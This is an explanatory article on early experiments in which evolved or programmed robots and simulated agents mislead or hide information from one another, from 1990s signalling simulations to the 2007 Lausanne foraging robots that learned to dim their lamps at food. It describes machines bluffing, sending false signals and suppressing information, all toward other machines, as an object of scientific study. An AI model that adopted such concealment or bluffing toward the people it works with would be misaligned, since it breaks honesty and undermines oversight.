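# Robots that learn to deceive other robots: the early experiments and what they showed

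## What counts as one robot deceiving another

A group in Lausanne, Switzerland, published experiments in 2007 in which small wheeled robots competed for space around a red lamp that represented food. Robots earned points for being beside the lamp. Each robot had a ring of blue light that the others could see, so a robot that lit up while beside the lamp could reveal the food's location and lose its place.

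Research on robot deception studies cases in which one machine benefits by misleading another or withholding information from it. The field takes most of its vocabulary from the biology of animal signals and some of its mathematics from game theory. The first agents studied, in the 1990s, existed only in software. Since 2007, researchers have bred, programmed and trained physical and simulated robots that mislead other robots or hide things from them.

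Accounts of the early experiments use "deception" in different senses. Newspapers called the Lausanne robots liars, but Mitri (2009) concluded in a doctoral thesis on the same robots, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, that they had concealed information without deceiving one another. Which description is right depends on a handful of definitions, most of which biologists developed for animals.

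### Cues and signals

In Mitri's glossary, a signal is a behaviour or trait that changes what another organism does, evolved because of this effect, and works because the receiver's response has evolved too. A cue also changes what others do, to their benefit, but did not come about for that reason. Examples include the noise of a small rodent brushing against the forest floor, which is a cue for a bird of prey, and a crowd of robots around a food source, which is a cue for any robot that can see it.

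Some robots get their behaviour from training, so it makes sense to widen "evolved" to include trained behaviour. A signal is then a behaviour that selection or training has shaped because of its effect on whoever perceives it. The receiver is the robot that perceives the signal or cue and may act on it.

Whether something is a signal depends on its history, so observing the behaviour alone is not enough to tell. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, give the example of a bird's tail. The tail evolved for flight and is not a signal, but its length is one if selection has made it longer than is best for flight because the extra length influences receivers. Similarly, a robot's blue lamp that flickers at random provides at most a cue. Its light becomes a signal once breeding has changed when the lamp lights up because of how other robots respond. Biologists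 suspect that many signals began as cues. For example, injured birds attract predators, and some birds now feign injury to draw predators away from their young.

### A loose and a strict definition of deception

In 1988 Bond and Robinson defined deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. They meant the definition to cover plants and fireflies as well as chimpanzees and people, so it does not require intent. The roboticists Wagner and Arkin later adopted it for their work on robots that decide when to mislead a pursuer.

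Searcy and Nowicki define deception similarly. A receiver registers something (Y) from a sender and responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. For example, animals usually give alarm calls when a predator is near, and the others usually flee. An animal deceives the others if it calls when there is no predator, they flee, and it eats the food they leave behind. The definition requires a benefit to the sender to rule out honest mistakes, since an animal that calls in error gains nothing by it.

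Biologists call this functional deception, to distinguish it from intentional deception, in which the sender means to plant a false belief. Intentional deception is hard to establish even in monkeys. It is not clear what would count as evidence of it in a robot whose whole controller is a few dozen numbers, so only the functional definition is usable here.

An observer learns what Y means from what usually goes with it and from how receivers respond. A flash of light can therefore be false only if most flashes are true, or at least were true when receivers developed their response.

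Mitri's thesis uses a stricter definition, in which a signal is deceptive only if it evolved because of its negative effect on receivers, compared with individuals that do not receive it. A gain for the sender is not enough. Great tits that give false alarms to clear a crowded feeding place meet this definition, as do ravens that lead rivals to empty food caches. The comparison is awkward to make with animals, but with robots an experimenter can switch off the lamps, or build robots that are blind to blue light, and compare the scores.

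### Unreliable signals and hidden information

A signal can be neither honest nor deceptive in the strict sense. Mitri calls signals "unreliable" if they leave receivers worse off than random signals would, and gives the example of animals bluffing about their strength. Among foraging robots, even a random signal has some value to receivers, as can be shown with some invented numbers.

Suppose six robots are at the food and two are at a patch of "poison", which loses them points. Each robot has a lamp that is on half the time, at random. A ninth robot heads for the patch with more lamps lit, or tosses a coin if they are equal. It reaches the food 91% of the time, just because more robots are there. A blind robot that picks a patch at random reaches the food 50% of the time. Now suppose the robots can change when they light up.

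| Behaviour of the eight robots | Average lamps lit at food | Average lamps lit at poison | Ninth robot finds food |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lamps flash at random | 3 | 1 | 91% |
| Robots at the poison keep their lamps on | 3 | 2 | 77% |
| Robots at the food light up only a third of the time | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Robots at the food stay dark, robots at the poison keep their lamps on | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The constant lamps at the poison are an unreliable signal, with the ninth robot scoring 77%, which is lower than it would get with random flashing but higher than it would get blind. This may be deception by Bond and Robinson's definition if the robots at the poison benefit, for example by facing less of a crowd when they reach the food themselves. It is not deception by Mitri's definition, because looking still helps the ninth robot; only the last row meets that definition.

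When the feeding robots dim their lamps, they withhold or reduce information that others could use, without indicating anything false. Biologists call this information suppression. That term describes what the sender does, but the dimming also counts as unreliable signalling because of what the receiver is left with.

Biologists disagree about whether withholding a signal is deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki report that Marc Hauser counts it as functional deception when an animal gains by staying silent where its species normally calls. They are not persuaded, because in most contests and courtships nobody expects cooperation. Even among animals that call over food, the convention may be to call only when there is more than one animal can eat, in which case an animal that keeps quiet about a small find breaks no convention. Robot experiments have a further reason to distinguish withholding a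 signal from sending a false one. A robot that follows a false signal can do much worse than one that gets no signal and has to guess, and an experiment can measure the difference.

### Why anyone expects deception

Researchers who studied animal behaviour once largely assumed that signals inform. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs challenged this assumption in a 1978 essay, whose argument Searcy and Nowicki retell at length. Natural selection favours whatever raises an animal's own survival and reproduction. If a mutant that deceives others leaves more offspring than an honest animal does, those offspring will also deceive, and deceivers will spread. Dawkins and Krebs concluded that senders should be expected to manipulate receivers, and that cooperation between the two needed explaining. The same argument applies to robots that an experimenter breeds for their individual scores, with controllers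 in place of animals and copies in the next generation in place of offspring.

But the argument doesn't explain why receivers, which are also under selection, would keep responding to signals that don't benefit them. A small example shows how far lying can go before selection on receivers limits it.

Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two corners. A robot that has found it shines a light towards one corner, and a second robot sees the light. If a fraction *h* of these lights are truthful, the second robot finds the food with probability *h* by following the light and ½ by guessing. Following the light therefore raises its chance of finding the food by *h* − ½, which is 0.4 when nine lights in ten are truthful, 0.1 when six in ten are, and zero when half are. If fewer than half are truthful, the second robot does best by going to the corner the light doesn't point to.

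Suppose the first robot loses *k* points to crowding whenever the second robot reaches the food. Its average loss then depends on how receivers respond to lights.

| | Receivers follow the light (*h* above ½) | Receivers ignore it (*h* equal to ½) | Receivers go the other way (*h* below ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender points to the food | *k* | *k*/2 | 0 |
| Sender points to the empty corner | 0 | *k*/2 | *k* |
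| Sender stays dark | *k*/2 | *k*/2 | *k*/2 |

Lying beats telling the truth only in the first column, where most lights are true. If controllers with better scores leave more copies, liars will multiply there, and each new liar will push *h* closer to one half, where lying stops working. In the bottom row, a sender that stays dark loses *k*/2 however receivers respond to lights, because a robot that sees no light can only guess. Hiding the food saves less than a successful lie, but it does not depend on other robots being honest.

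The threshold of one half comes from the symmetry of the example. Suppose instead that the signal is an alarm, that fleeing loses an animal 1 point, and that staying put when there is a predator loses it 100. The animal then does better by fleeing whenever more than one alarm in a hundred is true, so liars can lie much more often before receivers stop responding. Biologists call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by responding to it than by ignoring it. According to Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal Reliability and Intraspecific Deception*, signals should be honest on average once evolution has settled down, although a sender can sometimes exploit a quirk in the receiver's senses. A signalling system that works may well contain a steady number of lies, but probably a small one.

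### What may keep signals honest

Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, and then the sender has no reason to lie. Krebs and Dawkins considered this case in a second essay in 1984. According to Noble's summary in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, they expected conflicting interests to produce an arms race between manipulative senders and sceptical receivers, with signals that took more and more effort to produce. They expected common interests to produce quiet signals that took little effort.

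When interests do conflict, the best-known explanation for why signals stay honest is that they are a burden to send. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed this handicap principle in 1975, and Hurd's *Honest Signaling* calls it by far the most influential hypothesis in the field. Zahavi thought, for example, that only a high-quality peacock could carry its train and survive. His first version did badly when other biologists turned it into genetic models. Alan Grafen developed the version that lasted, showing in 1990 that honest signalling can be stable if the signal reduces a poor-quality sender's fitness more than a good one's.

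Suppose two robots dispute a charging place, and a bright lamp means "my battery is full, so I can outlast you". A robot gains 3 points if the other believes its signal. Running the lamp takes 1 point from a robot with a full battery and 5 from one with a nearly empty battery, because it may stall. Lighting up therefore gains the first robot 2 points and loses the second 2, so the lamp is a reliable signal even though neither robot has any interest in honesty. This works only if the robot with the emptier battery loses more by running the lamp. If both lost 1 point, both would light up, and the lamp would not show whose battery was full.

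In the Lausanne arena, robots could emit blue light without any direct penalty. Doing so put a robot at a disadvantage only if it attracted competitors, and this disadvantage fell on robots whose light accurately signaled food. Handicaps, which keep signals honest by burdening dishonest signalers more than honest ones, therefore could not have kept those robots honest.

Kinship might. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours an act that costs the actor something and helps somebody else. The condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

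*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the actor, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Cost and benefit count offspring gained or lost. In artificial evolution the robots' scores stand in for these, since the scores determine how many copies each controller leaves. Relatedness runs from 0, for robots that an experimenter has mixed at random, to 1, for robots with identical controllers. The reasoning is that a gene for helping can spread through the relatives who carry it, even while it costs the helper.

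The two-corner example shows the rule at work. Suppose that receivers follow lights, and that finding the food is worth *v* points to the second robot. If the first robot points to the food and does not stay dark, its own average loss rises from *k*/2 to *k*, so *c* is *k*/2. The second robot's chance of success rises from one half to certainty, so *b* is *v*/2. Hamilton's rule then favours the honest light if *r* is greater than *k*/*v*. With *k* at 2 points and *v* at 5, relatedness has to exceed 0.4. Robots with identical controllers should point to the food, and strangers should keep it to themselves. (Comparing honesty with lying, and not with silence, doubles both *b* and *c* and leaves the threshold where it was.)

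Biologists have found this hard to test in animal communication because they can rarely measure how honest a signal is and cannot easily control how closely related the animals are. Mitri gives these difficulties as one reason for working with robots, where an experimenter can do both.

### Evolved, trained and programmed deceivers

A robot can come to mislead another in quite different ways, and the phrase "robots that learn to deceive" blurs them.

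In artificial evolution, the experimenter starts with a population of controllers filled with random numbers. Each controller drives a robot for a while and earns a score. The experimenter copies the highest scorers, recombines them, alters a few bits at random, and repeats this for hundreds of generations. In the Lausanne experiments, each controller's numbers stayed fixed throughout its robot's trials, so the population changed over generations, as a species does, without any single robot learning.

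Reinforcement learning adjusts a robot's controller by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure changes the controller's numbers to make highly rewarded actions more likely. This is closer to what people usually mean by learning.

Deception can also be programmed explicitly, with an engineer specifying when and how the robot should mislead. Wagner and Arkin did this. An experiment with such a robot can show that the deception works or that the rule for choosing when to deceive is a good one, but not that deception arises without being programmed.

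The same problem arises more subtly with evolved and trained robots, where it depends on what the robots are rewarded for. If they are scored only on food and still send false signals, competition produced those signals. If the reward rises whenever an opponent guesses wrong, the experimenter has rewarded deception directly. That result can still be useful, but it is much weaker evidence that robots develop deception on their own.

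### Questions for each experiment

These distinctions come down to five questions that one can put to any experiment in which robots are supposed to have deceived each other:

- Was the signal false, or did the sender only hold something back?
- Did the sender gain by it?
- Did the receiver lose, compared with a robot that perceived nothing?
- Did the robots learn the behaviour, through evolution or training, or did somebody program it?
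- Did anyone show it on physical robots?

The third question distinguishes the loose definition from the strict one, and answering it requires a control experiment. Even if a group of robots scores lower on average with lamps than without, the drop may come from a few robots that respond disastrously to the light, while most lose nothing.

A "robot" in this literature is often software. Artificial evolution has to test hundreds of controllers in every generation, and physical robots run in real time, so most researchers evolve the controllers in a simulator and transfer the results to hardware afterwards, if at all. A good simulator may be an adequate substitute, but it includes only the physics its programmers put in. Mitri describes research on how cockroaches gather in which physical robots predicted the insects' behaviour better than software agents did, because the software didn't account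 for robots hiding behind objects or one another. An omission like that could change the result of a contest that depends on which robots can see each other's lights.

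## Simulated agents that evolved to signal or bluff, 1991 to 2005

Most of the researchers who first evolved communicating agents in software were trying to explain how honest signalling could survive, rather than looking for lies, because Dawkins and Krebs had given good reasons to expect manipulation. It was also unclear how signalling could start. As Mitri points out, an animal gains nothing by signalling until others respond, and they have nothing to respond to until somebody signals. Many modellers avoided this problem by giving their agents a ready-made channel, such as a sound that one agent could make and another could hear, and letting the meanings of the sounds evolve.

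### When both sides gain

Werner and Dyer (1991), in *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms*, simulated a species whose females could see males and make sounds but couldn't move, and whose males could move and hear but were blind. When a male reached a female, they mated and had offspring. Werner and Dyer did not reward good signals directly, but pairs that found each other quickly bred more. Over many generations, the females evolved sequences of sounds that guided the males, and the males evolved to follow them. Selection did not favor lying, because a female that sent a male the wrong way lost the mating too.

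MacLennan and Burghardt (1993) rewarded communication more directly. Each agent had information about its surroundings that the others lacked, and both sender and receiver scored whenever the information got across. According to Mitri, stable communication evolved under this rule. That is unsurprising, because the experimenters were selecting for it.

### When the sender gains nothing

Ackley and Littman (1994), in *Altruism in the Evolution of Communication*, criticized models in which a speaker scores whenever its listeners do better, because fitness in such models is just a measure of communicating well. They built models in which a truthful speaker got no tangible benefit. They spread a large population over space, and an agent's signals carried about as far as its offspring settled, so most of its listeners were relatives. Communication still evolved, but it also allowed what they called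 "information parasites" to exploit the truthful signalling around them, and the populations went through complicated long-term changes as a result.

Oliphant (1996), in *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication*, separated the conditions more cleanly. By Saussurean communication he meant that a whole population shares one code, which turns each state of the world into its own symbol and turns the symbol back into the same state. He ran four simulations:

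- When he selected agents for both sending and receiving well, a shared code evolved.
- When he selected them only for receiving well, it did not.
- When he still selected only for receiving, but agents met the same partner repeatedly and could adjust to how that partner had behaved, a shared code evolved again.
- It also evolved when he arranged the population in space, which Oliphant attributed to kin selection, the process that Hamilton's rule describes.

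Mutation alone may explain the failure in the second case, where senders gained nothing directly from either honesty or lying. If an agent's score doesn't depend on how it sends, selection doesn't remove mutants that use the wrong symbols, so the code can decay. Honesty may also carry a small penalty, because agents compete for places in the next generation and a sender that raises a stranger's score lowers its own rank.

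Mitri objects to calling the behaviour in Ackley and Littman's models altruistic, because senders lose nothing by signalling. This affects how much the result proves, since Hamilton's rule is then satisfied at any relatedness above zero, and even a few relatives among the listeners should be enough to favour signalling. A harder test would make the sender lose something when the listener gains, as happens when the listener comes over and eats the food.

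### Kinship or geography

Placing offspring near their parents surrounds an agent with relatives, but it also makes those relatives compete with one another. If an honest signal lets a neighbour raise two more offspring, and the neighbourhood only has room for a fixed number of agents, those two displace two others that are, on average, just as closely related to the sender, so the sender's genes become no more common. Noble, Di Paolo and Bullock explain in *Adaptive Factors in the Evolution of Signalling Systems* that this cancellation can occur when agents interact over the same distance as their offspring disperse. Ackley and Littman had deliberately made those two distances roughly equal so that agents would signal to relatives.

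So something else about the layout might have kept their agents honest. Di Paolo's *A Little More than Kind and Less than Kin* (1999) objected that spatial models of communication generally credited kinship without showing that it was responsible. He then published his own model in *Ecological Symmetry Breaking Can Favour the Evolution of Altruism* (2000), and Noble and colleagues describe that model in detail.

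One agent has found food and gives one of two signals, and a second agent responds in one of two ways. In two of the four combinations, the second agent reaches the food and the two agents split it equally. In the other two, the finder is alone with the food and gets a larger share, which Di Paolo could set anywhere above one half. Agents inherit both a signal and a response, and with random inheritance half of all encounters end in sharing.

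Without space, cooperation never settled above one half. With space, agents gathered into clusters, and sharing became common and stable as long as the finder had little to gain by keeping the food. The level of sharing fell linearly as the finder's solitary share rose, and returned to one half when that share reached about 0.65. This protection is fairly weak, since it disappears once a selfish signal brings in about 30% more food than an honest one.

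Offspring born at the edge of a cluster tended to land outside it, where they found few partners and died before breeding, so most lasting family lines began near the centre. Selfish agents could invade the centre for a while, but the energy available there couldn't support them once they became even slightly more numerous. They died out locally and left a gap, and then sharers moved back in or the cluster split in two.

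Krakauer and Pagel (1995), in *Spatial Structure and the Evolution of Honest Cost-Free Signalling*, had similarly found that "islands" of honest signallers survived among dishonest ones even though the signals were cost-free.

This doesn't rule out kinship. Noble and colleagues accept that, with a suitable definition of relatedness, one could describe Di Paolo's clusters as kin selection, or as agents returning favours. Simple estimates of genetic relatedness in the model were inconclusive. Di Paolo's objection is best taken to mean that finding honest signalling in a spatial model isn't enough to establish that kinship caused it, because the spatial layout changes several things at once.

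In 2005, Mirolli and Parisi came close to varying kinship while keeping the geography fixed. Their agents foraged among edible and poisonous objects and could evolve signals that helped others tell them apart. The average quality of the "language" improved as agents became more likely to communicate with their siblings. Mitri treats the result only as indicative because Mirolli and Parisi gave no statistical analysis, and she notes that their signals also carried no penalty for the sender. Nobody had yet run the experiment with a real penalty and enough replication to trust the trend. Later work on kinship among robots set out to do that.

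### Threats that exaggerate

De Bourcier and Wheeler, at the University of Sussex, studied agents with conflicting interests. In *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving* (1995), which continued work they had begun a year earlier, they simulated animals that threatened one another over food and examined how far the animals would exaggerate.

De Bourcier and Wheeler started with 30 of these "animats" and 1,200 particles of food on a square plane. Each particle held 45 units of energy. An animat used 1 unit per time step to stay alive and 2 to move. If it touched another animat, they fought, and it lost 100 units per time step. An animat died when its energy reached zero and produced one offspring when it reached 1,000 units. The offspring inherited its parent's genes, with occasional mutations. The animats were not scored, so selection depended on which ones kept enough energy to survive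 and reproduce.

Each animat moved partly at random. Hunger made it more likely to head for food it could smell, aggression made it more likely to head for other animats, and a perceived threat made it more likely to move away from them. Each direct move toward another animat raised its aggression by a tenth, and any other move lowered it by a hundredth. Aggression was useful because an animat that drove others off had more of the surrounding food to itself.

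Whenever another animat was in sight, an animat displayed a threat of strength

*S* = *A* + (*C*/100) × *A*

where *A* is its actual aggression and *C* is an inherited number between 0 and 100. An animat with *C* at 0 was truthful and one with *C* at 100 claimed to be twice as aggressive as it was. Displays used up energy in proportion to *S*, at either 0.002 or 0.2 units of energy per unit displayed. Animats began with an aggression of 100. At that level a truthful display cost 0.2 units at the low rate and a full bluff 0.4, which is trivial next to the cost of moving. At the high rate the figures were 20 and 40, so a full bluff burned nearly a whole particle of food.

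In de Bourcier and Wheeler's simulations, animats that exaggerated by more than 75% were by far the most successful in each of many runs when displays carried a small penalty. Mutation kept reintroducing more truthful animats, but they failed to establish themselves. When the penalty was large, animats that exaggerated by less than 50% always dominated, though some bluffing was still advantageous. The researchers then raised the penalty much further to eliminate bluffing, and the whole population died out.

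Receivers in that experiment were built to take every threat at face value. De Bourcier and Wheeler then let the receivers' response evolve too. Each animat inherited a weight, from 0 to 200%, by which it multiplied any threat it received. The researchers also widened the range of displays, so that an animat could show anything from no aggression to twice its actual aggression.

| Energy cost per unit displayed | Most successful displays, fixed receivers | Most successful displays, evolving receivers | Most successful weight given to threats |
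|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 175–200% of actual aggression | 150–200% | 150–200% |
| 0.2 | 100–150% | 0–50% | 150–200% |

When threats were easy to make, they were mostly inflated, and receivers inflated them further instead of discounting them as one would expect. The dominant kind of receiver acted as if the dominant kind of bluffer were between 2.25 and 4 times as aggressive as it was. De Bourcier and Wheeler attribute this to animats having no other information about an opponent. An animat that ignored threats would act only on its own aggression and get into ruinous fights.

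In the low-cost run they describe, however, somewhat less heedful receivers displaced the most heedful ones for a time. They retreated less and so attacked more. This raised their aggression, and therefore their displays, and more cautious animats gave ground to them. Slightly milder bluffers also did better in these periods, possibly because an aggressive animat can make a big display without much exaggeration. Extreme bluffers and extremely heedful receivers later came back.

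De Bourcier and Wheeler took their first experiment as support for the handicap principle, since higher costs made displays more reliable. Their second experiment makes this less convincing. In the first, animats could exaggerate their aggression but not understate it, so anything that shrank their displays also made the displays more honest. Once animats could understate, costly displays fell below the honest level, to less than half of actual aggression. De Bourcier and Wheeler reply that receivers compensated, since a receiver that doubles a half-strength display judges the threat correctly. That is a fair reply, but it also applies to bluffs. If nearly every animat displays twice its actual aggression, a display of 200 normally goes with an aggression of 100, and it is no longer clear that the display is false.

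Receivers also did not seem to lose by paying attention to threats, which counts against deception in the strict sense. Animats that gave threats less than half weight, and so came closest to not perceiving them at all, did worse than those that heeded them.

However, the rule for movement could also explain the receivers' credulity. A perceived threat was the only thing that specifically pushed an animat away from others, so an animat that gave threats no weight had no means of keeping its distance. A high weight may therefore have spread because it helped animats avoid collisions, regardless of what the displays revealed about aggression. De Bourcier and Wheeler report no runs with displays of random strength, which would have separated the two explanations. They called the two runs with evolving receivers suggestive and said they still needed to find out how much the results depended on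 settings other than the cost of display.

### What the modellers left out

Mitri criticises abstract models in general for omitting noise, the physical environment and differences between individuals, all of which can shape a signalling system. The agents' bodies had little effect in most of these simulations. De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats did have bodies, discs that could collide, but a particle of food disappeared as soon as one animat landed on it, so two animats never had to crowd around the same food.

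Crowding of that kind puts honest signallers at a disadvantage even when sending the signal carries no penalty of its own. Di Paolo's game included such a disadvantage, but he chose its size. In a physical arena, its size would depend on how many robots fit around the food, how hard they push, and how many have already found it without help.

The simulated animals' actions also revealed very little to others. An animat's eye registered how much of its view other animats filled, but its rule for movement did not account for whether they were getting closer. An animat charging at full speed therefore looked the same as one wandering past, and only its display revealed its aggression, whereas a real animal in the same position would see the charge coming.

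*Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* (Quinn, 2001) describes an early attempt to evolve signalling without a ready-made channel. Pairs of simulated robots, each with only eight distance sensors, evolved to coordinate their movements, so any signal had to develop out of movement. Starting from ordinary behaviour could explain how signalling begins, because receivers can evolve a response to cues before any robot has evolved a signal. It also makes secrecy harder, since a robot that sends no signals still reveals information by where it stops.

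## The Lausanne foraging robots of 2007

Dario Floreano, a roboticist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and Laurent Keller, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Lausanne, wanted to know when animals evolve to share information even though sharing it harms them. The obvious subjects, highly social animals, have long generations and are hard to breed in a laboratory, so Floreano and Keller bred robots instead, working with Sara Mitri and Stéphane Magnenat.

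Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied how closely related the robots in a group were and whether selection acted on single robots or on whole groups. Robots shared information if they were close kin or if groups competed as units, as theory predicted. The claim of deception comes from the one combination with neither kinship nor competition between groups.

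The loss from honest signalling came from robots getting in one another's way, whereas in Di Paolo's game the modeller set its size.

### The arena

The researchers put ten robots at random places in a square arena, three metres on each side. Two round objects, "food" and "poison", stood near opposite corners and glowed the same red, which the robots could see from anywhere in the arena. The food stood on a disc of grey paper and the poison on a disc of black paper, each 25 cm in radius. A robot could tell the objects apart only by driving onto the paper, where a sensor on its underside could distinguish grey from black. Without other information, it was as likely to try the poison first as the food.

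Each robot had two tank-like tracks, a camera with a 360-degree view, and a ring of blue light that the other robots could detect.

Every 50 milliseconds, each robot read its sensors and adjusted its tracks and lamp. In each cycle, it gained one point if it detected food beneath it and lost one if it detected poison. A trial lasted 1,200 cycles, or one minute, and each group went through ten trials.

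Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and robots sometimes pushed each other away from the food. Mitri gives the robots' radius as 6 cm and the food's as 10 cm, so a robot touching the food has its centre 16 cm from the middle and takes up about 44 degrees of the circle. Eight robots therefore fit around the food, with a little space left over. A ninth, wedged in behind them, would have its centre about 25 cm from the middle, at the edge of the paper around the food. A robot that lights up at the food and attracts the last two robots therefore risks losing its own place.

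### A controller made of thirty numbers

The controller was a small neural network with ten inputs wired directly to three outputs. Two inputs came from the floor sensor. One jumped to 1 when the robot detected food, and the other when it detected poison. After the robot left the paper, the input's value shrank by 5% every cycle, which gave the robot a memory that lasted a second or two. The other eight inputs came from the camera and measured the average amount of red and of blue in each quarter of its all-round picture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

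Every output was a weighted sum of the ten inputs, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1:

*output* = tanh(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀)

where the *x*'s are the inputs and the *w*'s are the weights. Two of the outputs drove the tracks, forwards if positive and backwards if negative, and faster the further they were from zero. The third output worked the lamp, which was on whenever the output was above zero. Everything a robot did therefore depended on 30 weights. Its "genome" was a string of 240 bits, with 8 bits for each weight, which allowed 256 different values between −1 and 1.

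An example with invented weights shows how such a robot can come to hide food. Suppose the lamp's weights are −0.9 for the food input, +0.2 for the poison input, +0.5 for each of the four red inputs, and zero for the four blue inputs. The tanh function keeps the sign of its input, so the lamp is on if the weighted sum is positive.

| Where the robot is | Food input | Poison input | Red inputs, added up | Weighted sum | Lamp |
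|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.2 | On |
| At the poison | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.7 | On |
| At the food | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | Off |

This controller doesn't represent rivals or what they might do when they see a light. The robot turns off its light at the food because one negative weight outweighs the input from the red glow. If the robot drives away, the food input fades, and the light comes back on after 30 cycles, or 1.5 seconds.

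A single mutation can produce such a robot. If the eight bits of a weight form an ordinary binary number, flipping the first bit moves the weight by about 1, half its range. A robot with a food weight of +0.1 lights up at the food because its weighted sum there is +0.6. Flipping the first bit changes the weight to −0.9, which gives the robot in the table.

Eight other weights, which connect the blue inputs to the two tracks, determine how a robot responds to blue light. If the weight from a left-hand blue input to the right-hand track is positive, the robot turns towards a lit robot on its left, and if it is negative, the robot turns away. A robot's signal and its response to other robots' signals can therefore evolve separately, although each is useful only if it matches the other.

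Mitri describes the controller as having an eleventh input, fixed at −1, so that the robot can act even when it senses nothing. That makes 33 weights and 264 bits. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) gives the same figures for the same kind of robot. The difference does not affect how the lamp example works.

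### One generation, step by step

Each population had 100 groups of ten robots. In the first generation every genome was a random string, so the robots moved and flashed without any relation to food. The researchers then repeated the following cycle for 500 generations:

1. **Score.** Each group runs its ten trials, and each robot's points are added up.
2. **Select.** The best 20% are kept, which makes a pool of 200 robots.
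3. **Recombine.** Pairs of genomes are drawn at random from the pool. With a probability of 5%, the two genomes in a pair swap everything after a randomly chosen point. One of the two resulting genomes is kept and the other discarded.
4. **Mutate.** Each bit of the surviving genome flips with a probability of 1%.
5. **Regroup.** The new genomes go into 100 new groups of ten.

The figures come from Floreano and colleagues; Mitri gives 20% for the probability in the third step. At a mutation rate of 1% per bit, a new genome has 2.4 mutations on average, and about one in eleven has none.

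A robot's score depended only on the time it spent at the food and at the poison. Robots gained or lost no points for lighting up, attracting another robot or misleading one, so any pattern in how they used their lamps had to come from its effect on foraging.

### Why the breeding happened in a simulator

Testing 100 groups in ten one-minute trials each takes 1,000 minutes. Over 500 generations, that comes to 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days of continuous running in one arena, not counting time to charge the robots or return them to their starting places. This covers only one replicate, a single population bred from its own random start. The whole experiment had four treatments, each with 20 replicates with working lamps and 20 without, and would have taken about 152 years in one arena.

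The researchers therefore bred the robots in a simulator that modelled the physics of the real machines. Shorter experiments can run on hardware. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe a contest between predator and prey robots with ten replicates of 100 generations in simulation and three replicates of 25 generations with real robots.

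After evolving the controllers in simulation, Floreano and colleagues loaded some into real robots and reported that these behaved as the simulated ones had. The physical robots showed that the evolved behaviour worked outside the simulator, though no evolution took place in them. The team published a film of the real robots but no scores, so readers must rely on the team's description to judge how close the match was.

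### Four ways to choose the parents

The four treatments differed in the second and fifth steps of the cycle. Under individual-level selection, the 200 robots with the best individual scores formed the parent pool. Under group-level selection, the pool consisted of every robot in the 20 groups with the best average scores, including any that had done badly themselves.

For groups with a relatedness of 1, the researchers made 100 new genomes and copied each one ten times, so every group consisted of identical robots. For a relatedness of 0, they made 1,000 new genomes and assigned them to groups at random.

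As an example with invented numbers, suppose an honest robot lights up at the food and loses 20 points through crowding, while each of the other nine gains 10.

- Among unrelated robots under individual-level selection, the honest robot falls 20 points while its nine companions rise by 10. It is less likely to become a parent, and they are more likely to.
- In a group of identical robots, either all ten light up at the food or none do. If all do, each loses 20 points by its own light and gains 90 from the lights of the others, so the shared genome comes out 70 points ahead under either kind of selection.
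- Among unrelated robots under group-level selection, one honest robot raises the group's average by 7 points. This makes the group a little more likely to reach the top 20, in which case the honest robot becomes a parent along with nine others that may not have signalled at all.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for the two individual-level treatments.

To measure the benefit of communication, the researchers also bred control populations with the lamps disabled. These robots became good foragers too, and in every treatment more than half of them found the food within the first 30 seconds. Among these controls, identical robots under group-level selection scored highest and unrelated robots under group-level selection scored lowest. The two individual-level treatments scored in between and did not differ significantly from each other.

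Floreano and colleagues attribute this to how efficiently selection works in each treatment. Group-level selection would work badly with unrelated robots because an average score over ten different genomes is a poor guide to the quality of any one of them. When all ten robots share a genome, the average score is a better guide than one robot's score, which depends partly on where that robot happened to start.

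Because of these differences, the fair comparison is between each treatment and its own control. Mitri gives the change in average score over the last 50 generations:

| Robots in a group | Level of selection | Change from having lamps | Where robots tended to light up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (*r* = 1) | Group | +14.1% | At the food, or at the poison as a warning |
| Identical (*r* = 1) | Individual | +16.7% | At the food, or weakly at the poison |
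| Unrelated (*r* = 0) | Group | +7.1% | At the food, or weakly at the poison |
| Unrelated (*r* = 0) | Individual | −4.7% | Away from the food |

All four changes were statistically significant. The control in the second row started from a lower level than the one in the first, so the second row does not show that identical robots foraged best under individual-level selection. The smaller gain in the third row may partly reflect the same imprecise selection that held back its control, since honest robots there became parents only when everyone else in their group did too.

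### Two honest codes, one better than the other

Two signalling systems evolved in the treatment with identical robots and group-level selection. In 12 of the 20 replicates, robots lit up mostly near the food and were attracted to blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up mostly near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Even odds could easily produce a 12-to-8 split, so chance events early on may have decided which system a population evolved.

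Floreano and colleagues measured signalling by subtracting the share of time that robots were lit near the poison from the share of time that they were lit near the food. The result ranges from −1, for robots that light up only at the poison, to +1, for robots that light up only at the food. They measured the response by placing a robot 50 cm from a stationary lit robot and checking after ten cycles, or half a second, whether it had moved closer or further away. They ran this test four times for each robot. The test measures a robot's first reaction to a blue light, not where it would have ended up in a real trial.

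Populations that lit up at the food did better, scoring 259.6 on average, against 197.0 for those that warned of poison. The published article does not explain this scale, and a total over ten trials could in principle reach 12,000. Mitri gives the same two results as 0.43 and 0.33, where 1 would mean spending every moment at the food, so the original figures appear to be out of about 600. The food-signallers' 0.43 is better than it sounds, because the food had room for only eight robots in ten, and a group could not average more than 0.8 even if it started the trial there.

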